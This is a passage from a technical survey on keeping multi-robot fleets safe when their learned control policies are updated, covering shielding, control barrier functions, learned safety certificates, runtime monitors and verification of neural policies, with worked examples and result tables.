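In the basic design, a single bad proposal sends every robot back to the stored plan. In a warehouse with a hundred carts, a near miss in one corner would stop traffic in all the others. Sheikhi and colleagues tested a remedy called command blending. When a proposed plan fails the check, the decision module replaces one robot's commands with its stored ones and checks again, continuing robot by robot until the combined plan passes. In the worst case, every robot ends up on the stored plan, which is already known to be safe.

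With thirteen robots on the circle, 94% reached their targets when blending was used, and none did without it. With sixteen, the figures were 59% with blending and 0% without. In the failed runs, the group kept switching between the two controllers without making progress. This is one of several ways a filter can stall a group while keeping it safe.

In *MAMPS*, Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) reached a similar solution from a different starting point, model predictive shielding. The backup is a fixed rule to brake as hard as possible and then stand still. At each step, the shield computes where the proposed commands would take the group, then simulates braking from there. If every robot would stop without a collision, the next state is recoverable and the shield allows the commands.

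If the check fails, the shield makes only the endangered robots brake and repeats the check, because one robot's braking can endanger another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three robots in a row. The middle one is heading for an obstacle, so the shield makes it brake, but then the robot on its right would run into it. The shield makes that robot brake too, while the one on the left keeps following its learned policy. Trying every combination of braking and driving robots would take 2ᴺ checks for N robots, more than a million for twenty. Expanding the set of braking robots step by step takes about N checks at most, though it may stop more robots than necessary.

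These simulations used learned policies, unlike the tests of Black-Box Simplex. With four robots and four obstacles, the policies alone kept a robot safe in fewer than half of the cases, even though their training had penalised collisions. With the shield, every robot stayed safe in all 500 runs of each setting. The shielded group reached its goals almost as often as the unshielded one when there were three robots, but much less often when there were four, probably because the robots got in each other's way and had to brake.

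Braking by rule has an advantage over replaying stored commands because a braking robot can react to its actual speed. A stored sequence cannot correct for disturbances, so uncertainty about the robots' positions grows as it runs. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that the model predicts the motion exactly, while Black-Box Simplex can check a plan against a range of disturbances.

Both methods need a central computer with access to the joint state and every proposed command. They can handle a mixed fleet, provided that each robot sends the command its own policy proposes. If the central computer instead predicts the commands with its own copy of the policy, someone has to update that copy at the same moment as the robot's.

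### A filter that changes the command as little as possible

Switching to a backup is excessive when slowing down slightly would be enough. A control barrier function (CBF) allows such small corrections. It combines a function h of the joint state, which is non-negative when the group is safe, with a limit on how fast h may fall.

For two robots at positions p₁ and p₂ that must stay at least a distance d apart, a natural choice is squared distance minus squared minimum distance:

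h = ‖p₁ − p₂‖² − d².

This is positive while the robots are farther apart than d and zero exactly at the limit. Using squares keeps the rate of change simple. With velocities v₁ and v₂,

dh/dt = 2 (p₁ − p₂) · (v₁ − v₂),

where the dot stands for the scalar product. This rate is negative when the robots approach each other. The CBF condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

with a positive constant γ that the designer chooses. The safety margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. Even if the robots use the full allowance all the time, h falls as h(0)e^(−γt), which gets ever closer to zero but never becomes negative. The safe set is therefore forward invariant.

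The filter now looks for the commands u₁ and u₂ that satisfy this condition and differ least from what the policies proposed. If the commands are velocities, it solves

minimise ‖u₁ − π₁(o₁)‖² + ‖u₂ − π₂(o₂)‖²
subject to 2 (p₁ − p₂) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ −γh and to the robots' speed limits.

A larger group has one such condition for each pair of robots. The policies π₁ and π₂ appear only in the first line, as the target the filter stays as close to as possible. The safety condition doesn't contain them, so the proof still holds when they are replaced.

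An illustrative case shows what the filter does. Two robots are 1.0 m apart and heading straight for each other, the minimum is 0.6 m, and γ is 1 per second. Then h = 1.00 − 0.36 = 0.64. If they close at a speed c, the squared distance falls at a rate of 2 × 1.0 × c, so the condition requires 2c ≤ 0.64. The closing speed may be at most 0.32 m/s, or 0.16 m/s for each robot if they share it equally. If both policies propose 0.30 m/s, the filter cuts both commands to 0.16 m/s. The limit tightens as the robots approach:

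| Separation (m) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest closing speed (m/s) | 1.44 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.175 | 0 |

Few papers in this area include a flight test, but Llanes, Abate and Coogan tested a filter of this family on two real drones in 2022, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*. An unsafe controller directed both drones to the same point, and the filter kept them apart, updating its commands 100 times a second on small onboard computers. It allowed for disturbances within stated bounds, and a backup controller took over if the optimisation had no solution. The test was limited to two drones moving in a vertical plane.

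Engineers can write h by hand when the limit is a distance. For more complicated systems, they may train a neural network to serve as h, and this learned certificate can itself go out of date.

### When a neighbour doesn't do its share

If every robot runs its own filter, the two robots in the example must agree on how to divide the 0.32 m/s. An equal split is one option. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) gives three ways to divide the constraint according to the robots' acceleration limits. The three methods differ in how much information each robot needs about the other, and all of them guarantee safety as long as the robots keep to their shares.

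Suppose robot 2 exceeds its half of the bound and drives at 0.30 m/s, while robot 1 keeps to its permitted 0.16 m/s. They now close at 0.46 m/s, above the 0.32 m/s bound. Robot 1's filter will slow it as the gap narrows, but if its speed limit is still calculated as if robot 2 were slowing too, the centres will be 0.6 m apart after about a second and still closing. A filter that also measured robot 2's speed would let robot 1 advance at no more than 0.02 m/s at first and make it back away once the gap fell below 0.97 m, as long as nothing stood behind it.

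A new policy can't cause this failure by itself if robot 2 has a working filter, because that filter would cut its command too. The danger comes from neighbours without a filter, such as forklifts with human drivers, and from updates that change the filter along with the policy. For example, a new release might let each robot use 60% of the permitted closing speed, assuming the other will use 40%. When an updated robot meets one that still uses 50%, they may close at 0.352 m/s, 10% above the bound, although both filters work as designed. Engineers can avoid this by using the same division across the whole fleet and changing it only on all robots at once.

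### What the layer takes for granted

A policy update does not invalidate the proofs above, but it can violate their assumptions by taking the robots into situations the designers had not considered.

Speed is the clearest example. Assume that the designers chose a sensor with a range of 5 m because the robots never drove faster than 2 m/s and needed only 3.0 m to stop. Now the company raises the speed limit to 3 m/s so that a new policy can deliver goods faster. While reacting, each robot covers 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 m, and braking takes another 9/4 = 2.25 m. The manoeuvre must therefore start at

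2 × (0.3 + 2.25) + 0.6 = 5.7 m.

Two robots that first see each other at 5 m will collide even if both react as planned, and no filter can prevent it. With these numbers, the sensor supports speeds up to just under 2.8 m/s. Such a collision could also happen without any official change if the old policy happened to stay below 2 m/s and nobody had written that limit into the safety layer. A speed limit that matters for safety therefore belongs in the safety layer, where a new policy cannot exceed it.

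By contrast, the simulated rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) had plenty of room to stop. It drove at no more than 0.8 m/s, so it needed only 0.41 m of clear space to stop safely, and its sensors reached 2 m. Its obstacles also stood still, so it didn't need extra distance for another robot to stop.

A safety layer makes the gentler braking in the earlier example harmless, because the layer can apply the full 2 m/s² whatever the policy commands. But if the new policy has the robots carry heavier loads and the brakes can then deliver only 1.6 m/s², a layer that still calculates with 3.0 m will brake too late.

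The choice of γ also depends on how hard the robots can brake. With γ = 1 per second, the CBF condition makes two robots closing at 4 m/s start to slow when they are about 8 m apart, and each has to brake at only about 1 m/s². With γ = 4, they could keep their speed until they are 2.2 m apart, but each would then have to brake at 4.3 m/s², more than twice its limit. The condition assumes that a robot can change its velocity instantly, so a filter for real robots must include the braking limit. Llanes and colleagues do this by continuously checking that a backup controller with realistic limits could still bring the drones to safety.

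A larger policy network can delay the safety layer if they share a processor. In the stopping example, increasing the reaction time from 0.1 s to 0.2 s raises the required distance from 3.0 m to 3.4 m. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware and setting a time limit for their outputs.

The optimisation may also have no solution. Suppose a robot in a narrow aisle has neighbours approaching from both sides at 0.30 m/s, each 0.9 m away. The CBF condition with γ = 1 allows a closing speed of only 0.25 m/s at that distance, so the robot would have to move away from both neighbours at once, which is impossible. This doesn't happen if the neighbours' filters slow them as required. If it does happen, the robot needs a fallback rule, usually braking, but here braking would still leave both neighbours closing at 0.30 m/s. A policy that sends more robots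 through narrow aisles makes such cases more likely, even if the filter is unchanged.

### Policies that come to depend on their filter

Developers often train a policy with the safety layer switched on, especially on real machines. The layer prevents accidents, but when it overrides a command, the training data don't show what that command would have done.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, then tested them with and without a safety layer. The following results show how often the spacecraft docked successfully for one training algorithm and one type of safety layer.

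| Docking task | Penalty for interventions in training | With the layer | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a plane | No | 92% | 34% |
| In a plane | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| In three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| In three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the plane, policies trained without a penalty failed about two-thirds of the time once the safety layer was removed. The pendulum policies did equally well without it. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point varied in whether the policy came to depend on the layer, and penalizing each intervention made dependence less likely. A fleet's retrained policy can therefore depend on the layer even if its predecessor, trained by the same procedure, did not.

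Phan and colleagues found a stronger effect when they trained policies for a pendulum on the corrected commands instead of the policy's own. In a test from 1,000 starting positions, every run soon produced a command that the safety layer would have had to replace. When they kept the bad commands in the training data with a heavy penalty, no run did. The policies trained on corrected commands did worse because their training data contained no evidence that their own commands were bad.

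Training with the filter also has benefits. In *FAITH* (2026), a new policy trained through a fixed, previously learned filter performed about as well as the policy originally trained alongside that filter, which suggests that a fleet could keep its filter through an update. Policies that did not learn how the filter would alter their commands performed worse at the task and were slightly less safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise calls using the same filter in training and operation critical, because the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. Changing the filter can therefore affect how well a policy works even if the policy itself stays the same.

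### Can a filter hide a worse policy?

The main objection to relying on a filter, raised earlier, is that its corrections can hide a decline in the policy. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a policy trained behind a shield does not inherit the shield's guarantee. An unsafe policy may also trigger such frequent or large corrections that the robots' behavior ends up far from what the policy specified. In an extreme case from *Learning When to Act* (2026), a safety layer intervened on 80.6% of the steps of a pendulum task, so a conventional controller was in effect choosing most of the actions.

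A policy's dependence on its safety filter does not matter if the policy never runs without it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows mathematically that a policy trained behind a filter can converge to the best policy the safety limits allow, provided that the filter prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible. Dependence on the filter then does not reduce performance, and engineers can update the policy without changing the filter that guarantees safety.

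The reply is right as long as the filter's assumptions hold, but it leaves out how often the group tests them. If 1,000 robots each have a filter that intervenes twice a day, and one intervention in 10,000 fails because of a slippery floor or a late measurement, the group will average one failure every five days. If a new policy needs ten times as many interventions, there will be two failures a day, even though the filter and its proof haven't changed. The group has a second line of defence only if its policy is usually safe without the filter.

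Engineers should therefore treat the intervention rate as a safety measurement. Retraining can lower it. Phan and colleagues let their rover's policy learn from the situations in which the backup controller had taken over, then tested each version without the backup from the same 1,000 starting positions. The original policy would have triggered the backup in 100 runs. That number fell to 79 after 20,000 updates, 43 after 50,000, and 8 after 71,000. The rover also reached its target in 970 runs instead of 865, so it had not become safer just by doing less. For a deliberately undertrained artificial pancreas controller, retraining cut the number of runs that would have triggered the backup from all 1,000 to none.

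*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) also used data from the safety controller to reduce such takeovers, while changing the original policy as little as possible. All of these results come from simulations of single systems. In a group, a robot's policy could learn to avoid triggering its own filter by forcing neighbours to give way, which would only move the interventions to other robots.

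Testing the old and new policies from the same starting positions allows a fair comparison of their intervention rates. In service, the rate also depends on traffic, so it can rise in a busy week even if the update is sound. Counting interventions per encounter between robots removes some of this effect, and recording the size of each correction distinguishes a slight slowdown from an emergency stop. A lower rate does not always mean the policy has improved, because a filter with a blocked sensor also intervenes less.

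During a gradual rollout, the counts should cover both robots in each encounter. If updated robots push ahead more, the filters on robots still running the old policy may do most of the extra braking, and a log that covers only the updated robots would then show an improvement.

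## Does a learned safety certificate still hold after retraining?

The barrier filter in the previous section needs a function h that is non-negative in safe states and may fall no faster than γh. Robots have limited brakes and motors, so they can't change velocity instantly, and a formula based on distance alone isn't enough. For many robots nobody has found a suitable formula, so engineers train a neural network to serve as h. Whether this learned certificate still holds after a policy update depends mainly on whether its inequality contains the policy.

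### When no formula is known

Some robots with limited brakes still have a formula. If two robots can each accelerate in any direction at up to a, their centres are D apart and they close at a speed c, one candidate is

h = √(4a (D − 0.6)) − c.

With a = 2 m/s² and D = 2.6 m, the root is 4 m/s, the highest closing speed from which both robots can still stop 0.6 m apart. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) tested a filter of this kind on simulated groups of robots. Almost all stayed safe, but many never reached their goals, because a robot braked as hard as it could whenever its filter found no permitted command.

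A quadrotor drone is harder to describe. Its propellers push along only one axis, so it has to tilt before it can brake sideways, and its stopping distance depends on its tilt and rotation as well as its speed. Engineers could in principle compute the largest safe set on a grid, but with ten values for each of the 12 numbers in the drone's state, the grid would have a trillion points for just one drone and one obstacle.

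Training checks the inequalities at many simulated states instead of on a grid, and adds a penalty for each one that fails. The inequalities require h to be non-negative in states labelled safe, to be negative in states labelled unsafe, and to fall no faster than γh. For example, if h is 0.5 and γ is 1 per second, h may fall by at most 0.5 per second. If it falls at 0.7 per second, the penalty is 0.2, and if it falls at 0.3, there is none. Training adjusts the network's weights until the total penalty, called the loss, is small.

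Even a loss of zero does not prove that the inequality holds between the samples. If it fails in one ten-millionth of the state space, a million random samples have about a 90% chance of missing that region entirely. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make ten decisions a second passes through 36 million states an hour. If those states were distributed like the samples, the fleet would enter the region about 3.6 times an hour on average. A single failure may not cause a collision, but the argument for forward invariance no longer applies.

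### One certificate for any number of robots

GCBF+ uses a graph so that its certificate doesn't need a new network whenever someone adds a robot. A certificate that took the joint state of the whole fleet as its input would need one. Every robot is a node in the graph, and so is every point where one of a robot's laser beams hits an obstacle. Edges connect a robot to all the nodes within its sensing radius R. All robots use the same network, which computes a value of h for each robot from its own state and those of its neighbours. The function h is called a graph control barrier function, or GCBF.

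A robot's neighbours change as the robots move, which doesn't happen with a fixed pair. If h jumped when a robot came into range, it could drop below zero without breaking the limit on its rate of change. The definition therefore requires that neither a neighbour at distance R nor a small movement of that neighbour affects h. The network gives each neighbour a weight, and in the experiments these weights shrank towards zero near R, although the training didn't explicitly require it.

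The theorem in *GCBF+* guarantees safety for a group of any size under the following conditions:

- Some policy satisfies the inequality dh/dt ≥ −γh for every robot in every joint state.
- Whenever h is non-negative for all robots, none of them is in a collision.
- The group starts with h non-negative for all robots.
- The commands the robots carry out satisfy the inequality all the time and do not jump from one state to the next.

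The result doesn't depend on the total number of robots because only so many fit within the radius R without colliding. A large fleet therefore consists of overlapping neighbourhoods, none of which exceeds a fixed size. While a robot's neighbours stay the same, its h stays non-negative by the usual argument. When they change, h doesn't jump, so the argument can start again from a non-negative value.

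Zhang and colleagues train the certificate and the policy together. In each round, they run the current policy in simulation and label the states it visits. A state counts as unsafe if the robot is in a collision, and as safe if the current policy avoids collisions for the next 32 time steps, about a second for most of their robots. Collision-free states that lead to a collision within that time stay unlabelled. A central optimiser then computes the commands that satisfy the inequality and differ least from those of a simple goal-seeking controller, much as a barrier filter would. The policy network learns to imitate these commands from local observations alone, so the robots don't need a central computer once deployed.

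Training took about three hours on a desktop computer, with eight robots and eight obstacles. The networks then controlled up to 1,024 simulated robots. In two settings with fairly simple dynamics and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the robots reached their goals without a collision. Across all the tests with more than 1,000 robots, some of them far more crowded, the paper reports that over 80% of the robots avoided collisions.

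These are good results for networks trained on eight robots, but at 80% of 1,024, about 200 robots may still have collided. A group that met all the theorem's conditions would have no collisions. Either the inequality failed somewhere, or some robots started outside the certified set, or the simulation's finite time steps invalidated an argument that assumes continuous time. Zhang and colleagues did not verify the trained networks and call doing so "difficult, if not impossible". The theorem covers any function that meets its conditions, but nobody has shown that these networks meet them.

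The tests on real drones were smaller. Up to eight drones swapped places across a circle while a laptop computed their commands 50 times a second. In 32 repeats with six drones, none collided.

### What a new policy does to the certificate

The barrier inequality dh/dt ≥ −γh can hold in two senses. It can hold for one policy π, meaning that the command π chooses satisfies it at every state. It can also hold within the robot's physical limits, meaning that at every state the robot can carry out at least one command that satisfies it.

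A cart approaching a shelf shows why this matters. Let s be the distance it has left before it comes too close, and v its speed. Under the old policy it brakes at 2 m/s², which takes a distance of v²/4, so a natural certificate is

h = s − v²/4.

If the cart brakes at a rate b, then h changes at the rate v(b/2 − 1). When b = 2 m/s², h stays constant, so a cart at the edge of the safe set stays at the edge until it stops. The updated policy from the first section brakes at only 1.6 m/s². At a speed of 2 m/s, h falls by 0.4 m per second, so a cart at the edge leaves the safe set. The same function h is therefore a certificate for the old policy but not for the updated one.

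The second statement is still true, because the brakes can still deliver 2 m/s². But the new policy doesn't use them fully, so the certificate holds after the update only if a filter like the one in the previous section enforces the inequality.

GCBF+ lies between these cases. Its theorem covers any commands that satisfy the inequality, so a filter could keep using the old h with a new policy. But the filter in the paper is the central optimiser, which is not used in service. Robots there run the policy network directly, and the rate of change of one robot's h depends on what its neighbours do. Zhang and colleagues explain that the inequality holds in operation if all the other robots follow the policy used in training. They give this as the reason their method did better than a planner that had to guess its neighbours' movements. A mixed fleet violates this condition. Handwritten filters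 can also divide the permitted closing speed inconsistently, as the previous section showed, but an engineer can read each filter's share in the code. In GCBF+ the division is implicit in the weights of the policy network, and retraining can shift it without anyone noticing.

The safety labels used to train the certificate also go out of date. A state was labeled safe if the old policy avoided collisions from there for about a second. If the new policy brakes more gently, some of these states are no longer safe, and the old certificate will overstate their safety. Retraining both the policy and certificate networks takes only a few hours, but the new pair is as unverified as the first.

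### One barrier for every map

A learned certificate may stop applying when obstacles such as shelves are moved, even if the policy hasn't changed. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) study when a single network can serve every arrangement of obstacles. They describe the vehicle relative to one obstacle, evaluate the same network once for each obstacle, and give the safety filter one inequality per obstacle. Their certificate's condition is that some allowed command is safe, so it doesn't involve the policy.

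The relative description must include everything that determines how it will change, a property called closure. An aircraft moving in a vertical plane shows what can go wrong without it. When the aircraft approaches an obstacle from below, it can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it. When it approaches from above, it can brake with its engine, which in this model is stronger than gravity. A description with only distance, speed and tilt relative to the obstacle cannot distinguish the two approaches. In tests starting from below, where braking could have prevented a collision, the aircraft collided in 16 of 65 cases with a barrier trained on this description, against 5 with a barrier that also received the direction of the obstacle.

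When some information is missing, the inequality can still hold for the worst value the missing quantity might take. Bhave and Khound prove that if it does so throughout a bounded set of relative states, it holds for every obstacle on every map. The vehicle then stays safe until it leaves that set, provided that a single command satisfies the inequalities for all obstacles at once. They assume that such a command exists.

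They also give a test that engineers can apply before training. A quadrotor's state has 12 numbers, and a spherical obstacle has four, for its centre and radius. Moving the whole scene in any of three directions, or turning it about the vertical, doesn't affect safety, which removes four of the 16. A description with fewer than 12 independent numbers may therefore omit information relevant to safety. One with nine failed the test, and the barrier trained on it satisfied the inequality at only 70% of the sampled hovering states near the edge of the safe set. A description from the drone's point of view passed, and the barrier trained on it satisfied the inequality at 99% of those states.

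Bhave and Khound only partly verified the inequality. For a simple point robot and the planar aircraft, they sampled small boxes of states at random and computed bounds that cover every state in a box. They confirmed the inequality in 99.6% and 97.2% of the boxes, respectively. For the quadrotor, they checked only individual states. They call the result a statistical estimate, so even the point robot has no complete proof.

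In the flight simulations, the filter also had a look-ahead check that simulated each command for either one time step or one step followed by 1.3 s of braking. If a command failed, the controller tried more cautious ones and braked if none passed. The following results come from quadrotor flights that started at rest on 24 maps not used in development.

| Barrier in the filter | Look-ahead check | Collisions in 288 runs | Reached the goal |
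|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | One step | 0 | 99.0% |
| Learned | With braking | 0 | 97.2% |
| None | One step | 23 | 91.7% |
| None | With braking | 10 | 88.9% |
| Handwritten, cautious setting | With braking | 0 | 99.3% |

Both the barrier and the check help. Without the check, the learned barrier allowed 5 collisions in 576 runs. Even with the check, some runs entered the 0.4 m safety margin around an obstacle, by up to 25 cm. The handwritten barrier was just as safe here, but the learned one did better when the drone started fast and close to an obstacle. It classified 48 of 288 such starts as safe, compared with 27 for the handwritten barrier, and none of the 48 ended in a collision.

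For a fleet, the paper's main limitation is that the obstacles stand still. A neighbouring robot moves, and its next move depends on its policy. In the theorem, the neighbour's command would be another missing quantity, and the inequality would have to hold for the worst possible command. This would make the certificate independent of the neighbour's policy as well, but many encounters that are harmless in practice would count as unsafe, because a neighbour with equally strong motors can cancel a robot's braking by accelerating towards it until the neighbour reaches top speed. Bhave and Khound also kept the same goal-seeking controller throughout, so the claim that their barrier would still hold under a new policy follows from the mathematics and was not tested.

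### Repairing a certificate from its violations

If the robots run without a filter, the certificate has to fit the policy they actually use. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, look for the places where it doesn't. Their method needs no equations of motion, only a way to run the system, and works as follows:

1. Run the policy from many random starting states.
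2. At every observed state, check whether the robot is in an unsafe state, whether h is negative and whether h is falling too fast. The monitor estimates the rate of change from two consecutive observations.
3. Save every state at which a check fails.
4. Retrain the policy and the certificate on the saved states, or retrain the certificate alone and leave the policy as it is.

A second version of the monitor estimates how soon a violation could occur, given a limit on acceleration, so it also saves states from which one could occur soon.

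The main test simulated a delivery drone with a learned policy in a city with 1,024 other drones that followed fixed routes. The original policy and certificate came from an existing training method. The researchers compared their monitors with a simpler one that saved only the unsafe states, and averaged the results over 50 new runs.

| Training data for the repair | States saved | Time in safe states | Time with h ≥ 0 | Time with an acceptable rate of change |
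|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original networks) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate violations | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Predicted violations | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

The certificate monitor removed about 86% of the unsafe time, compared with 44% for the simple monitor, even though it saved fewer states. Those states were more useful, probably because a violated inequality identifies the moments before a collision, when a different command could still have prevented it.

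The repaired drone still spent 0.87% of its time in unsafe states, or about one second in a two-minute flight. The limit on the rate of change failed about 9% of the time, so the repaired certificate did not prove the repaired policy safe. Yu and colleagues say that their method gives no guarantee and that a repaired policy could be worse than the original, though they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

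After a policy update, repairing the certificate alone is more relevant than repairing both it and the policy. Yu and colleagues tried the certificate-only repair on a simulated ship among 32 others. The ship's policy was almost always safe, but its certificate often failed. After 15,000 monitored runs and a further 20,000, the certificate had far fewer violations. An engineer could use the same procedure to fit an old certificate to a new policy, but tens of thousands of runs are practical only in a simulator. Repairing the policy as well would be another policy update. In a group where every robot learns, that update would change the neighbours' surroundings and could create violations that the saved states do not contain. The researchers leave such groups to future work.

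### Verifying only what lies ahead

A full proof covers every state, but a robot visits only a tiny fraction of them. A six-dimensional grid with 100 points along each dimension has a trillion points, while a single path through it needs about a hundred. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use this difference to verify a certificate while the system is running.

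At each step, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the robot could reach within a fixed time. It treats the policy as a black box and uses only a model of the robot's motion and the limits on its commands. If the region contains no unsafe state, no further check is needed at that step. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where h = 0, the edge of the certified set. The certificate is a ReLU network, a common type that divides the state space into many small cells and is linear in each. Within a cell, the conditions become linear inequalities that are quick to check. The monitor checks the cell containing that point, then works outwards through neighbouring cells until it has covered the relevant part of the edge. If a check fails, it triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

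Each monitoring result is already old when it arrives. If observations come every ε seconds and each check takes less than ε, a result may be up to 2ε seconds old before the next one replaces it. To guarantee a warning h seconds ahead (here h is a time, not the certificate), the monitor must look 2ε + h seconds ahead. The carts in the earlier examples need 1.1 s to react and stop from 2 m/s, so with observations every 0.1 s their monitor would have to look 1.3 s ahead.

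The test case was one simulated satellite approaching another, with a state of six numbers and a new command every 0.1 s. The researchers first tried to verify four certificates completely, then monitored 323 runs with each.

| Certificate network | Complete verification | Runs with a warning, looking 4 s ahead | Runs with a warning, looking 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Correct, after 50 s | 0 | 0 |
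| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Correct, after 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Violation found after 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor needed less than 16 ms per step on average, well within the control interval. It also found violations in the certificate that complete verification could not settle in two hours. It gave many more warnings with a 20 s look-ahead because a longer look-ahead covers more states, including many the satellite would never reach, and so includes more places where the certificate is wrong. The extra warnings don't mean that the satellite was in more danger. With the shorter look-ahead, even a faulty certificate was good enough in 318 of the 323 runs.

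The method suits policy updates well because the region of reachable states remains correct for any new policy that respects the same command limits. If the verifier confirms the inequality for every command within those limits, the result covers any such policy. If it confirms only that some suitable command exists, a filter still has to make the robot use it.

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may be too close to the edge for the fail-safe to work in time, and that checking many cells near the edge could slow the monitor. In a fleet, the region would also have to include every place the neighbours could reach. In 1.3 s, a cart with a top speed of 2 m/s can travel up to 2.6 m, and each neighbour adds a position and velocity to the states the monitor has to check. Henzinger and colleagues tested a single controlled satellite, so the 16 ms can't be applied to a warehouse.

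### Certificates that let robots give way

The certificates so far cover only safety, so a group of robots can satisfy them by standing still. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) adds a second function for each robot, a Lyapunov function V that is zero at the robot's goal and positive elsewhere. If V keeps shrinking, the robot must eventually reach its goal.

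Requiring every V to shrink all the time would prevent a robot from backing out of an aisle to let another one through. The paper therefore ties each robot's progress to that of its neighbours. For two robots, the conditions could be

dV₁/dt ≤ −V₁ + 0.5 V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ −V₂ + 0.5 V₁.

Suppose V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 4, so robot 2 is much farther from its goal. Robot 1's V may then grow at a rate of up to 1, which allows it to move away from its goal and make room. Robot 2's V must shrink at a rate of at least 3.5, so the sum of the two falls at a rate of at least 2.5. Adding the two conditions shows that the sum always falls at a rate of at least half its current value. Both robots therefore reach their goals, even though either may have to retreat for a while. A similar condition links the safety functions and prevents a robot at the edge of its safe set from leaving it. These conditions involve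 only a robot's current neighbours, which can change as the robots move.

This framework includes formal verification in the training, unlike GCBF+. It starts with a policy trained by trial and error or by imitating a conventional controller. A verifier then searches for states that violate the conditions, allowing for a stated error in the model of the robots' motion. These counterexamples become new training data. Zhou and colleagues then transfer the policy and certificates from a small system to a larger one with the same local structure, so they don't have to train and verify the larger one from scratch. They tested the framework in simulations of multi-robot coordination and vehicle platoons.

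The certificate conditions depend on each robot's policy, so the certificates can be assumed to hold only for the policies that Zhou and colleagues trained with them. After an update, the verifier has to check the new policy against the old certificates, and both need more training if it finds a counterexample. Where certificates transfer from a small system to a larger one, engineers could do this work on the small system. But the transfer requires matching local structures, and a gradual rollout creates neighbourhoods with different mixtures of old and new policies. Five robots that can each run either of two policies have 32 possible combinations, and certifying only fleets in which every robot runs the same policy covers two of them.

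## What can be proved about a team of neural policies before it is deployed?

A learned certificate is one way to prove that a team is safe. Engineers can also write the safety property as a formula and use a verifier to check whether the policies can violate it in any run of a model of how the robots move. The result applies only to the version of the policies that was checked, but it still matters for updates because engineers need an existing proof before they can carry it over to a new version.

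Fully verifying a team of neural networks is usually too large a problem to solve. Researchers make it smaller by limiting the length of time the proof covers, by verifying a simpler copy of the policies, by verifying an abstract plan that the policies must then follow, or by showing that a result for a few robots holds for any number. The choice of method also determines what a policy update invalidates.

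### How quickly the joint state space grows

If each cart on a warehouse floor of 20 × 20 cells is described only by the cell it occupies, one cart has 400 possible states, and each additional cart multiplies the number of joint states by 400. The last column shows how long a program would take to visit every joint state at a million states per second.

| Carts | Joint states | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
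| 1 | 400 | 0.4 ms |
| 2 | 160,000 | 0.16 s |
| 3 | 64 million | 64 s |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | about 4 months |
| 7 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | about 52,000 years |

Including speeds, loads and messages would make these numbers much larger, and real positions are continuous, so a verifier for real robots has to work with whole regions of states. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists team verification as an open challenge, partly because of this growth. A second reason is that robots often need policies with memory to coordinate, so the verifier must also consider what each robot might remember.

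### Verifying the networks in closed loop

The easiest properties to prove about a network concern a single decision. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must never drive forward, as long as its laser sensor's error stays within a stated bound. Existing network verifiers can check this without a model of the robot's surroundings, although the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A robot may still collide even if each of its decisions passes such a check, because small errors can add up over many steps.

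A closed-loop proof covers both the decisions and their consequences. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) develops one for several agents whose policies have memory. Each network takes an observation and its own memory as input, and updates that memory at every step. The memory could help a cart keep track of a neighbour that has just disappeared behind a shelf.

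A basic tool is bounded model checking, which checks whether a violation can occur within the first k steps. The verifier writes out k copies of the whole loop, each including every robot's network. Because the networks are piecewise linear, each copy can be written as linear inequalities plus yes/no variables that select the linear piece. A solver then searches for values that satisfy all these constraints but violate the property. If there are none, the property holds for k steps from every permitted start and under every disturbance in the model.

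The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, k, but the number of possible on/off patterns grows exponentially. A network with 16 on/off neurons has up to 65,536 patterns in one step and about 10⁴⁸ in ten steps. To avoid searching many of these patterns, Hosseini and colleagues first compute upper and lower bounds for every neuron, which often show that a neuron cannot switch.

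Such bounds are fast but can be too loose to settle the question alone. In one of the paper's examples, a tiny network adds y₁ − y₂ to its memory at every step and replaces negative results with zero. The value y₁ lies between 0 and 1, and y₂ between 0 and 2. Both come from the same inputs, and y₁ never exceeds y₂, so the memory stays at zero. Because the bounds treat the two values separately, they allow the memory to rise by 1 per step. They can prove that the memory is at most 2 after two steps but not after three, while the exact solver can prove both.

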